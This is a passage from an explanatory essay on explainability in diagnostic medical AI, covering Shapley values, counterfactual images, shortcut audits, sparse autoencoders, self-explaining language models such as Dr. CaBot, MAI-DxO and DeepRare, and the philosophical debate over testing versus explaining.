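Suppose a model gives a pneumonia risk of 0.10 with neither fever nor shadow, 0.30 with fever alone, 0.40 with the shadow alone and 0.80 with both. What the fever adds depends on whether the shadow is already there, so the method averages over both orders:

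| Order | Fever adds | Shadow adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever, then shadow | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Shadow, then fever | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The two averages add up to 0.70, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. For *n* findings, the Shapley value of finding *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

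The sum runs over every set *S* of the other findings, |*S*| is the number of findings in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those findings. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in *S* come before *i*. With 20 findings, the full calculation needs the model's output for more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for a particular type of model.

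If the patient had no fever, this model's predicted risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, a drop of 0.40, but fever's Shapley value is only 0.30. The value is lower because fever and shadow together add 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits that extra amount equally between them. Whoever calculates the values must also choose what to give the model when a finding is missing. Software often uses values from other patients, and the choice of patients affects the result.

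### Counterfactual images

Working out the probability of pneumonia without crackles took one line of arithmetic. Doing the same for an X-ray requires creating a new image that differs from the patient's as little as possible but gets the opposite diagnosis.

Changing pixels freely doesn't work, because faint changes that no person would notice can often flip a network's answer. Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic films. They use a generator *G*, a separate network that has learned to turn a list of numbers *z* into a chest film. One way to run the search is as follows:

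1. Find the numbers *z* for which *G*(*z*) reproduces the patient's film *x*.
2. Adjust *z* in small steps to reduce −log(1 − *f*(*G*(*z*))) + λ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖², where *f* is the diagnostic model's probability of pneumonia. The first term shrinks as that probability falls, and the second grows as the new film departs from the old one.
3. Stop when the probability drops below the threshold for a diagnosis, say 0.5, and compare the two films.

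If only the 67-year-old's shadow has faded, the shadow probably drove the diagnosis. If the metal marker in the corner has changed shape, the model has probably learned a shortcut. The search may miss the smallest possible change, though. The generator may also shrink the heart as it fades the shadow if large hearts usually accompanied shadows in its training films. The viewer then can't tell which of the two changes affected the diagnostic model's output. Kim and colleagues similarly object that these methods can't change one feature alone.

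### Audits that exposed shortcuts

The best evidence for explaining models after training comes from researchers looking for faults. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. To see how a network could recognise the hospital, they computed 7 × 7 maps for X-rays from the NIH. Many cells in these maps indicated the correct hospital, so the team subtracted the average to make the strongest stand out. These included the cells over the metal markers that show left and right.

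Those heatmaps explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. They showed how the pneumonia network could have used the hospital's identity, but the evidence that it did came from the experiment with altered pneumonia rates.

Networks trained at a single hospital also did worse elsewhere, even though they can't gain anything by recognising the hospital. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new films from there and 0.717 on NIH films. One trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. Neither did significantly worse on films from Indiana, but those included too few pneumonia cases to reveal a modest drop.

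A more alarming case came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the infection accurately on chest films. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the investigation combined explanation tools with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

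The way developers had gathered their data made shortcuts likely. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues warn that developers have gathered data in the same way for CT scans and other diseases.

They also argue that testing a model at another hospital isn't enough, because a shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that had learned to recognise portable films would do well at both but fail on a patient like the 67-year-old who walked to the radiology department. An explanation might reveal the shortcut even though the accuracy figure from the second hospital wouldn't.

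Later audits brought in physicians. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) generated counterfactual images for five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, and dermatologists identified what had changed. Some changes were medically sensible, such as those to the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but others were to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph.

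An explanation doesn't need to be as reliable for an audit as for a bedside decision. Developers can treat a suspicious heatmap as a lead and test it with an experiment, as Zech and colleagues did, and if the lead is false, they lose some time. The doctor treating the 67-year-old has one film and one heatmap, and can't run such an experiment.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

A newer method is meant to show what a network has found as well as where. This is hard because a single number inside a trained network rarely stands for one thing. It may rise for fluid around the lungs and also for a pacemaker. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) adopts a common explanation, that networks learn more features than they have numbers to hold them, so features have to share numbers.

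Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the sharing. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that a traditional autoencoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, while a sparse autoencoder expands it into a longer list in which most entries are close to zero.

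Renzulli and colleagues applied one to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest films and their reports, which summarises each film as a list *x* of 512 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features *z*, then tries to recover the original list:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

The tables of weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offsets *b* and *c* are what it learns. Training minimises

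‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zᵢ*|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity among the features, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each film with only a few of them. If two features are active for the 67-year-old's film, at 1.2 and 0.8, the reconstruction is 1.2 times the first feature's column in *W*₂, plus 0.8 times the second's, plus *b*. Researchers hope the first feature will mean something like "fluid around the right lung" and the second "enlarged heart", but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

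Some teams limit how many features the autoencoder can use at once, instead of applying the penalty. Kim and colleagues studied Virchow2, a foundation model for pathology (a large general-purpose model that others build on for particular tasks). Virchow2 describes each small patch of a tissue slide with 1,280 numbers. Their autoencoder, trained on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer, has 40,960 features but can use only 30 of them for any one patch.

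### Naming the features

The features come without names, so Kim and colleagues showed two pathologists the patches that activated a feature most strongly. They also trained an image generator to draw tissue from Virchow2's numbers, so the pathologists could see how the picture changed as one feature increased. Increasing a feature they had labelled "lymphocyte", for instance, added more of these immune cells to the picture.

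Most other teams have used language models to name the features, with less impressive results. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o described nearly all of 16,384 features, and the team tested whether each description could predict when its feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on F1, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level the researchers give for guessing. The clear ones included chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta and the word "however". GPT-4o was given only text, not the X-rays, so it may have missed features that are obvious in the images.

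Renzulli and colleagues gave the films to MedGemma, a medical model from Google that accepts images. It produced 21 distinct descriptions that were more than 70% accurate at picking out new films, where guessing would give 50%. MedCLIP's original numbers yielded only two. That's a real improvement, but 21 is small compared with 8,192, and MedGemma scored its own descriptions.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI scans. An AI judge was shown images that activated a feature and had to pick the correct description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of the 100 most promising features in a general-purpose model and 70 of 100 in a biomedical one. The study excluded patients with disease, so the features describe organs and types of scan, not diagnoses.

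Named features may also teach doctors something. Kim and colleagues examined a model that predicts from ordinary slides whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drugs. Two influential features corresponded to "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Pathologists hadn't previously linked hobnailing to the mutation, according to the researchers, so a bottleneck's list of concepts wouldn't have included it. The stronger of the two features had a correlation of only 0.33 with the mutation across 530 patients, and other hospitals would need to confirm the link.

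The quality of an explanation depends on the method used. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) used seven tasks for which pathologists had written down the known tissue signs. Crediting a prediction to a few concepts at a time recovered many of those signs, while spreading the credit over all concepts did no better than chance.

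### Changing a feature to see what happens

A good name for a feature shows only that the feature tends to be active when the thing it is named after is present. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it and see whether the output changes.

Kim and colleagues explained a model that had already been trained to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the features by their influence on each prediction and switched off the top five. The model then changed its answer to normal for more than 80% of 1,000 image patches it had called tumour. The most influential feature corresponded to sheets of large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which is what a pathologist would look for.

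They then planted a shortcut by training a classifier on slides in which tissue folds appeared with normal samples, and tested it on slides in which the folds appeared with tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it detected, fell from 0.990 to 0.612. Switching off five features that corresponded to folds raised sensitivity to 0.950 without retraining. For a doctor worried about metal markers, this is the most encouraging result so far, but the researchers knew which shortcut to look for.

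Shortcuts that nobody has planted are common, and they are harder to remove than planted ones. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models and found that differences between laboratories and scanners affected all of them. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove scanner differences from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. Using images of the same tissue from two scanners, they found the features that best distinguished the scanners and switched them off before training the predictor. On four kinds of slide not used in training, the average AUC rose from 0.614 with the foundation model's original numbers to 0.622. This small gain required switching off 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and on one of the four kinds the AUC fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

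In models that answer in words, single features have had real but partial effects. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found in *PSF-Med* that medical models often change a yes-or-no answer about a chest film when someone rephrases the question. In a version of MedGemma, they traced part of the problem to a feature that responds to formal language. The feature was highly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and barely active for "Big heart?", and the model was more likely to answer yes to casual questions. The answer for the 67-year-old could therefore depend on how the doctor words the question.

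Undoing the change in this feature completely reversed 23 of 158 such flips (15%) and on average undid 45% of the shift towards the other answer. Keeping the feature at zero for all questions cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The autoencoder helped to explain the fault, but much of this reduction was possible without it. Rewriting each question in a standard form, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, cut the flip rate to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by less.

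The results for MAIRA-2 were worse. Bouzid and colleagues amplified one feature at a time and had the model rewrite its reports on 7,906 X-ray studies. They looked for features that had clear descriptions and were likely to work, but the best one changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports didn't change at all, sometimes because the finding was already there. Other changes could have harmed a patient. Amplifying the feature for fluid around the lungs added a small amount of fluid to one report, as intended. But the original report had described a patch as a possible developing infection, and the new version attributed it to partial collapse of the lung, adding only that infection couldn't be completely excluded.

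### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activity perfectly, and researchers report the share of the variation it misses. That share was 0.54% for MedGemma, 2% for MedCLIP, and a little under 20% for Virchow2.

A faithful reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything. Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained network with random weights, and the best of them captured 91.5% of the variation, close to the 94.1% reached with the trained biomedical model. But the features from the random network were of little use for recognising anatomy, with AUCs of 0.606 to 0.651, against 0.907 for the trained model's own numbers.

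Even a small amount of variation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter. A metal marker takes up a tiny part of a chest film, and the numbers that encode it might account for well under 1% of the variation. Kim and colleagues made a more relevant check by feeding the diagnostic models the reconstructed numbers instead of the originals, and on average the predictions hardly changed. But an average over 100,000 samples could still hide an unusual patient whose diagnosis depends on what the autoencoder dropped.

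Bouzid and colleagues studied only one of the 32 layers in MAIRA-2's language model, and Sadanandan and Behzadan studied only one of the 34 in MedGemma's. Even a complete list of the features in one layer would not show how earlier layers produced them from the image, or how later layers turned them into a diagnosis.

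## The case for letting a general model explain itself in words

A doctor can ask a large language model why it ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis and get a reply in ordinary medical English, without anyone having to search the model's activity for features and name them. The case for relying on such replies is that doctors already know how to read and challenge them, because they explain cases to each other the same way.

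For the 67-year-old, the model might reply, "Fever, crackles and a shadow low in the right lung favour pneumonia. Heart failure is less likely, because the ankles aren't swollen and the heart looks normal on the film. A clot is still possible, since the patient took a ten-hour flight last week, and a CT scan would help confirm it or rule it out." The doctor can check each statement against the chart, the film or the patient. If the patient hasn't been on a plane for years, the doctor can see the mistake, correct it and ask for a new ranking.

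The model learned why long flights can cause clots from its training text, so nobody had to write down the reason, whereas Swartout wrote it down for calcium and digitalis. Nor did anyone have to put flights on a list of findings beforehand, which a concept bottleneck would require. The model can also explain the same diagnosis again in simpler words for the patient.

But the same model also generates the explanation, which may cite a true finding, such as normal ankles, that had no effect on how the model ranked the diagnoses. Researchers have mostly asked physicians to judge whether such explanations are medically sound, which doesn't establish whether they reflect how the model produced its ranking.

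### How a language model reaches a diagnosis

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and computes a probability for each possible next piece. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The first stage of training uses the same penalty as CheXNet, −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next in a training document. After training on enough textbooks and case reports, the model is likely to continue "fever, crackles and a new shadow, consistent with" with "pneumonia".

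Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, go through a further stage. Given a problem *x*, the model writes out step-by-step reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*. A program compares the answer with the known one and returns a reward *R*, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, training then changes each weight *w* as follows:

*w* ← *w* + α (*R* − *b*) · ∂ log *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*)/∂*w*

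Here *b* is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. If the model makes eight attempts at a case and two reach the right diagnosis, *b* is 0.25. Those two texts get a factor of 0.75 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.25 and become less likely. Companies vary this method and don't publish all of it.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a text that misreads a blood result but still reaches the right diagnosis gets the same reward as a flawless one. Over many problems, training should favor sound steps because they lead to right answers more often, but the reward doesn't check each step.

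The doctor may not see this written reasoning. OpenAI hides the raw text from users, so physicians who grade o1 or o3 grade the account the model gives in its answer.

Many medical systems add retrieval, which lets the language model search a library of articles. A separate network turns each article into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software also converts the model's query into numbers, then adds the closest articles to the model's input. The model can then cite those articles, and the doctor can look them up.

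### A stand-in for the expert at a case conference

The New England Journal of Medicine has published its clinicopathological conferences since 1923. In each, an expert physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues and argues for a diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system built to do the expert's part.

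Dr. CaBot starts from the initial description of the case and any images. It retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000 to use as examples of how experts reason. It then searches 1.6 million abstracts from leading clinical journals up to 25 times, with five results per search, and writes a discussion of the possible diagnoses, with citations. It can also turn the discussion into a narrated slide show. Users can ask follow-up questions, but it answers them without searching.

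Five internists read two discussions of each of 31 cases, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the original expert, without being told which was which. They misjudged the author of 46 of the 62 texts, counting one "unsure" as a mistake. Guessing would have got about half right, so the result suggests that they often noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Buckley and colleagues conclude instead that the internists couldn't tell the two apart. One internist credited a text by Dr. CaBot with "human speech patterns" and thought the expert's version sounded like AI.

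The internists also rated 44 of the texts, still without knowing who wrote them. Dr. CaBot scored higher than the experts on the quality of the differential diagnosis, the justification for each disease listed, the citations and how engaging the text was. These ratings measure how good an argument looks to a physician reading it, and the experts had written their texts to teach an audience.

On a benchmark the team built from 7,102 conferences, a version of Dr. CaBot answered 81% of the text-only questions correctly, compared with 76% for o3 without the extra tools. On tasks with images, the two scored almost the same, at 68% and 67%. Radiology was among the weaker subjects, with scores between 58% and 67%, so a doctor reading the explanation should probably check its description of the image first.

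A newer version of Dr. CaBot, built on GPT-5.4, worked from referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. It named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them. But only 26 of the 72 had a diagnosis from a full evaluation; for the rest, its answers were compared with the specialists' leading hypothesis. In a set of 26 cases where the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, Dr. CaBot named it in eight and ranked it first in six.

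### Patients in an emergency department

In published case conferences, someone has already selected the relevant facts. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) included 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each gave up to five diagnoses from the text of the records at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians, who didn't know who had written each list, scored the lists on the Bond scale, where 4 or 5 means that the list contains the correct diagnosis or something very close. The figures are the percentage of patients whose list scored 4 or 5.

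| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage, but the differences were no longer statistically significant by the time of hospital admission. The scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. The model and the physicians worked from text alone, whereas the doctor treating the 67-year-old can see how hard the patient is breathing. Even so, a model from 2024 did at least as well as experienced physicians on ordinary hospital notes, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to match or beat it.

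This part of the study says little about explanation, because the Bond scale scores only the list of diseases.

### A panel that asks for one test at a time

The doctor doesn't start with all the facts, and part of a good explanation is why a particular test should come next. Microsoft's MAI-DxO produces that kind of account. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, set out the design, in which one language model plays five doctors:

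- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises them after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and for tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would serve as well.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the tests exist and that the panel isn't contradicting itself.

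After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. For the 67-year-old, Dr. Hypothesis might start with pneumonia at 60%, heart failure at 25% and a clot at 15%. Dr. Challenger might object that pneumonia doesn't explain a swollen left calf, and Dr. Test-Chooser might then order a scan. A doctor who reads the record afterwards can see where the ranking changed and which finding came just before it did.

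The language model's explanation looks like the Bayes calculation, but the model apparently writes the revised probabilities directly instead of multiplying likelihood ratios that a reader could dispute. Brodeur and colleagues compared such estimates with reference values on five primary-care cases. o1-preview did about as well as the older GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 clinicians varied far more than either model's.

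Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 NEJM cases. A second language model had access to the case file and released a finding only when the panel requested it. If the panel ordered a test that wasn't in the published case, the second model generated a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

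The version in Science, which Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) covered on 22 October, uses newer models and was right in 83% of the cases. The physicians were right in 22% of cases from memory and in 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Access to those sources cuts the system's advantage from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. The physicians were also generalists working alone, on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists or a team.

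The panel's contribution is smaller than these figures suggest. The Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) gives results for the underlying models with and without the panel. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the hard cases, so the panel added about four points. GPT-5.5, a newer model from April 2026, scored 72% alone and almost 87% with the panel. On emergency cases it scored about 85% either way. When the debate changes the accuracy, it must be affecting some of the answers, but the emergency results suggest that it can also lead to the same answer the model would have given alone.

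### Settling on a diagnosis too early

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from the Science paper that shows where the panel helps. A patient had been falling repeatedly and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. With the panel, the system connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 on their own sometimes kept their first impression despite later evidence.

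In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Rao and colleagues describe the same weakness. According to M3 Global Research's summary, the models settled on a diagnosis too early when the evidence was uncertain and several diseases were plausible. Rao and colleagues concluded that such models aren't ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

This is compatible with the high scores elsewhere, because a model can often name the right disease and still handle the alternatives badly on the way. But it weakens the argument for explanations in words. A model that settles on pneumonia at the first mention of fever can still write a fluent paragraph on why a clot is unlikely. That paragraph would reflect the same early commitment, which makes it less useful to a doctor who wanted it as a check on the diagnosis. GPT-5.5's lower score without the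 panel is also a reason not to assume that each new model will fix the problem by itself.

### Looking up the references

A citation lets a doctor check a model's claim without relying on the model. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in February 2026) describes DeepRare, a system built around this idea. DeepRare converts a patient's symptoms into standard terms, searches the web and databases of earlier cases, and runs existing diagnostic programs. A language model drafts a list of possible diseases from the results. The system then looks up each disease and reconsiders it, and if it rules them all out, it searches further. Each disease in the final list comes with a chain of reasoning and links to sources.

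DeepRare uses DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, by default. On cases described by symptoms alone, its first choice was right 57% of the time on average, against 33% for the best single model in the comparison. The searches and tools account for much of this difference, as GPT-4o went from 26% on its own to 55% inside the system. On 163 hospital cases, DeepRare's first choice was right 64.4% of the time, compared with an average of 54.6% for five specialists in rare diseases.

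The abstract also reports 95.4% agreement by experts with the system's "reasoning chains", but that figure is the average share of references that physicians marked as accurate, not a score for the steps of the argument. Ten physicians reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians per case, and marked a reference as accurate if it was "both reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnostic decision". They had no way to tell whether a reference had influenced the diagnosis.

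The figure also doesn't show that the diagnoses were right. If these 180 cases were typical, the system's first choice was wrong in about 40% of them, so the physicians probably accepted many sound references for a wrong diagnosis. They rejected some references because the diagnosis was wrong, and others because the system had invented a web address that looked real but led nowhere. Invented addresses are easy to detect by clicking on them.

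Buckley and colleagues took 659 claims from published case discussions and tested whether AI systems could find the article originally cited for each. Dr. CaBot, which uses retrieval, included that article in its first ten suggestions for 54% of the claims, compared with 27% for o3 without retrieval. The true success rate is probably higher, because some of the other suggestions may have supported the claim just as well. Retrieval clearly helps, but a doctor still has to open the article and check whether it supports the claim.

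### Grading the reasoning itself

Medical schools already had a way to grade written reasoning, the Revised-IDEA scale. It gives up to 10 points for how well a write-up summarises the case, ranks the possible diagnoses, explains the leading one and deals with the alternatives. Brodeur and colleagues applied it to 20 virtual teaching cases, not to the emergency patients. The preview version of o1 got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups. GPT-4 did so on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and doctors in training on 16 of 72.

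The grading was consistent, with the two scorers agreeing on 79 of the 80. But physicians who know why a clot is unlikely may not write it down, and they lose points for that. Also, when a model scores near the maximum, the scale can't show whether its successor reasons any better.

A more practical test on the same teaching cases was whether the first list of diagnoses included those that would be dangerous to miss. The typical o1-preview list included 92% of them. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the trainees, but with at most 18 lists per group, the test could only have detected a large difference. So o1-preview had a big lead in explanation scores but no demonstrable lead in catching dangerous diseases.

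Zhao and colleagues had specialists classify 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses didn't include the right disease. Only five failures came from a factual error in the reasoning, and another five from a mistake in linking evidence to the argument. In 77 cases, the system had picked a disease that closely resembled the right one, and in 31, a related disease. In the largest group, 82 cases, the reasoning had a sound logical structure, but the system gave some findings too much weight and others too little. In one of them, it overweighted a common antibody and underweighted a very low enzyme level that pointed to the right disease.

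Written explanations make it easy to check facts and references, but those checks would have caught perhaps ten of those 200 failures. The Bayes calculation gives each finding a numerical weight, while a paragraph may express that weight only with the word "favours". The doctor treating the 67-year-old could confirm every finding and open every link, and still not notice that the model had given too much weight to the fever and too little to the swollen calf.

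## The case for testing instead of explaining

Zhao and colleagues found DeepRare's 200 failures by comparing its lists with diagnoses they already knew, without needing its written reasoning. Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers would rely on this kind of comparison for all diagnostic AI. They would have a hospital check how often a system is right, for which patients, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. If the results are good enough, they would let a doctor act on the output without knowing what produced it.

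*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Among opponents of a requirement, the author whom others cite most is Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. London's argument, from 2019, goes roughly like this:

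1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because in some fields, such as structural engineering, explanations rest on well-understood causes. An engineer who can explain why a bridge will hold has good grounds for believing that it will.
2. Medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.
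3. Where causes are poorly understood, a careful trial is better evidence than a convincing theory.
4. A less accurate diagnostic system misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests they don't need.
5. So nobody should give up accuracy for the sake of explanation, unless there is evidence that patients gain something that makes up for the loss.

Many cases in medical history support the third premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, developed it and died more often than those taking a placebo. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail there, although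 a theory supported each one.

London proposes that regulators approve each system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from several places and then in trials comparing it with usual care, and someone would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. In London's view, the model was right about what it had learned to predict, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home, a use nobody had tested. That seems correct, but the researchers saw the danger because they could read the model. A trial might have revealed it too, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home with pneumonia.

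The fourth premise matters only where requiring an explanation reduces accuracy, so London's argument is stronger for images, such as those of the lung nodules, than for tables of clinical data.

### A false sense of understanding

Explaining a black box afterwards doesn't change its accuracy, so opponents need a different argument against it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) offered one in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. The philosopher Holm (2023) sets out their reasoning in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. A heatmap highlights an area, but the doctor has to guess what the model detected there, and people tend to guess what they would have looked for themselves. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia sees a bright patch over the 67-year-old's lower lung and assumes that the network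 found consolidation. The map then seems to confirm the doctor's opinion, regardless of what the network was responding to.

Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that current explanation methods can't justify relying on a model's output for a single patient. They want developers to validate systems on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't fare disproportionately badly. They don't reject explanation tools altogether. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk, Ghassemi recommended them for auditing models, but thought doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

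Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a broader case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Like Rudin, they object that a simpler model fitted to a black box can't match the black box perfectly. A doctor who reads the simpler model's reasons may therefore feel better informed without being so. They call this "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for almost the same image. After a mistake, an investigator would have only an approximation to work from, or several if the system chains several black boxes.

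Rudin recommends building interpretable models. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, because giving up deep learning on images or genetic data could reduce accuracy too much. So they disagree mostly about how large that loss would be, which varies by task.

They make an exception for rationing. If predictions of kidney damage determine who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because people should know in advance the rules by which they could be denied a machine.

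The criticisms of post-hoc explanations by Rudin and by Babic and colleagues apply mostly to simplified copies of a model. Babic and colleagues themselves suggest letting doctors ask for outputs on altered inputs, such as the 67-year-old's record without the fever, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

Holm defends approximations too, comparing them to the ideal gas law. The law falsely treats gas molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains why pressure rises with temperature. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that an approximation can improve users' working knowledge of a system and help clinicians justify their decisions. But physicists know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressure, while a doctor looking at one heatmap has no comparable guide to where the method fails. Holm accepts that producing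 explanations of that standard is still a challenge.

### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose that reliability, rather than explanation, can justify a doctor's trust in an algorithm. They first argue that explaining one algorithm with another only moves the problem. If a tool *P* produces a heatmap to explain a network *A*, the doctor has to know whether *P* is right about *A*, and *P* may be just as hard to inspect.

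They call their alternative computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. More formally, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable system that has so far been lucky. Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is of the reliable kind:

- Developers have checked its outputs against known solutions and experimental data.
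- They have tested whether its results depend on quirks of the model, such as a poor simplifying assumption.
- It has a record of successes and failures in use.
- Experts have examined and endorsed it.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to follow the computation. However, Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to act on. They give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Even if all the doctors believe the algorithm and put safety first, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

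The argument about *P* and *A* is weaker than it looks. A short decision tree fitted to a network isn't opaque. It may not always agree with the network, but developers can measure how often it does. The definition of reliability also leaves open how reliable a system has to be. And Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that trust doesn't require transparency.

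### How well people know their own reasons

Supporters of testing often add that hospitals have never asked doctors for this much explanation. London describes clinical judgment as a product of the network in the clinician's head, which other people can't inspect either. A doctor may recognise pneumonia immediately and work out the reasons afterwards.

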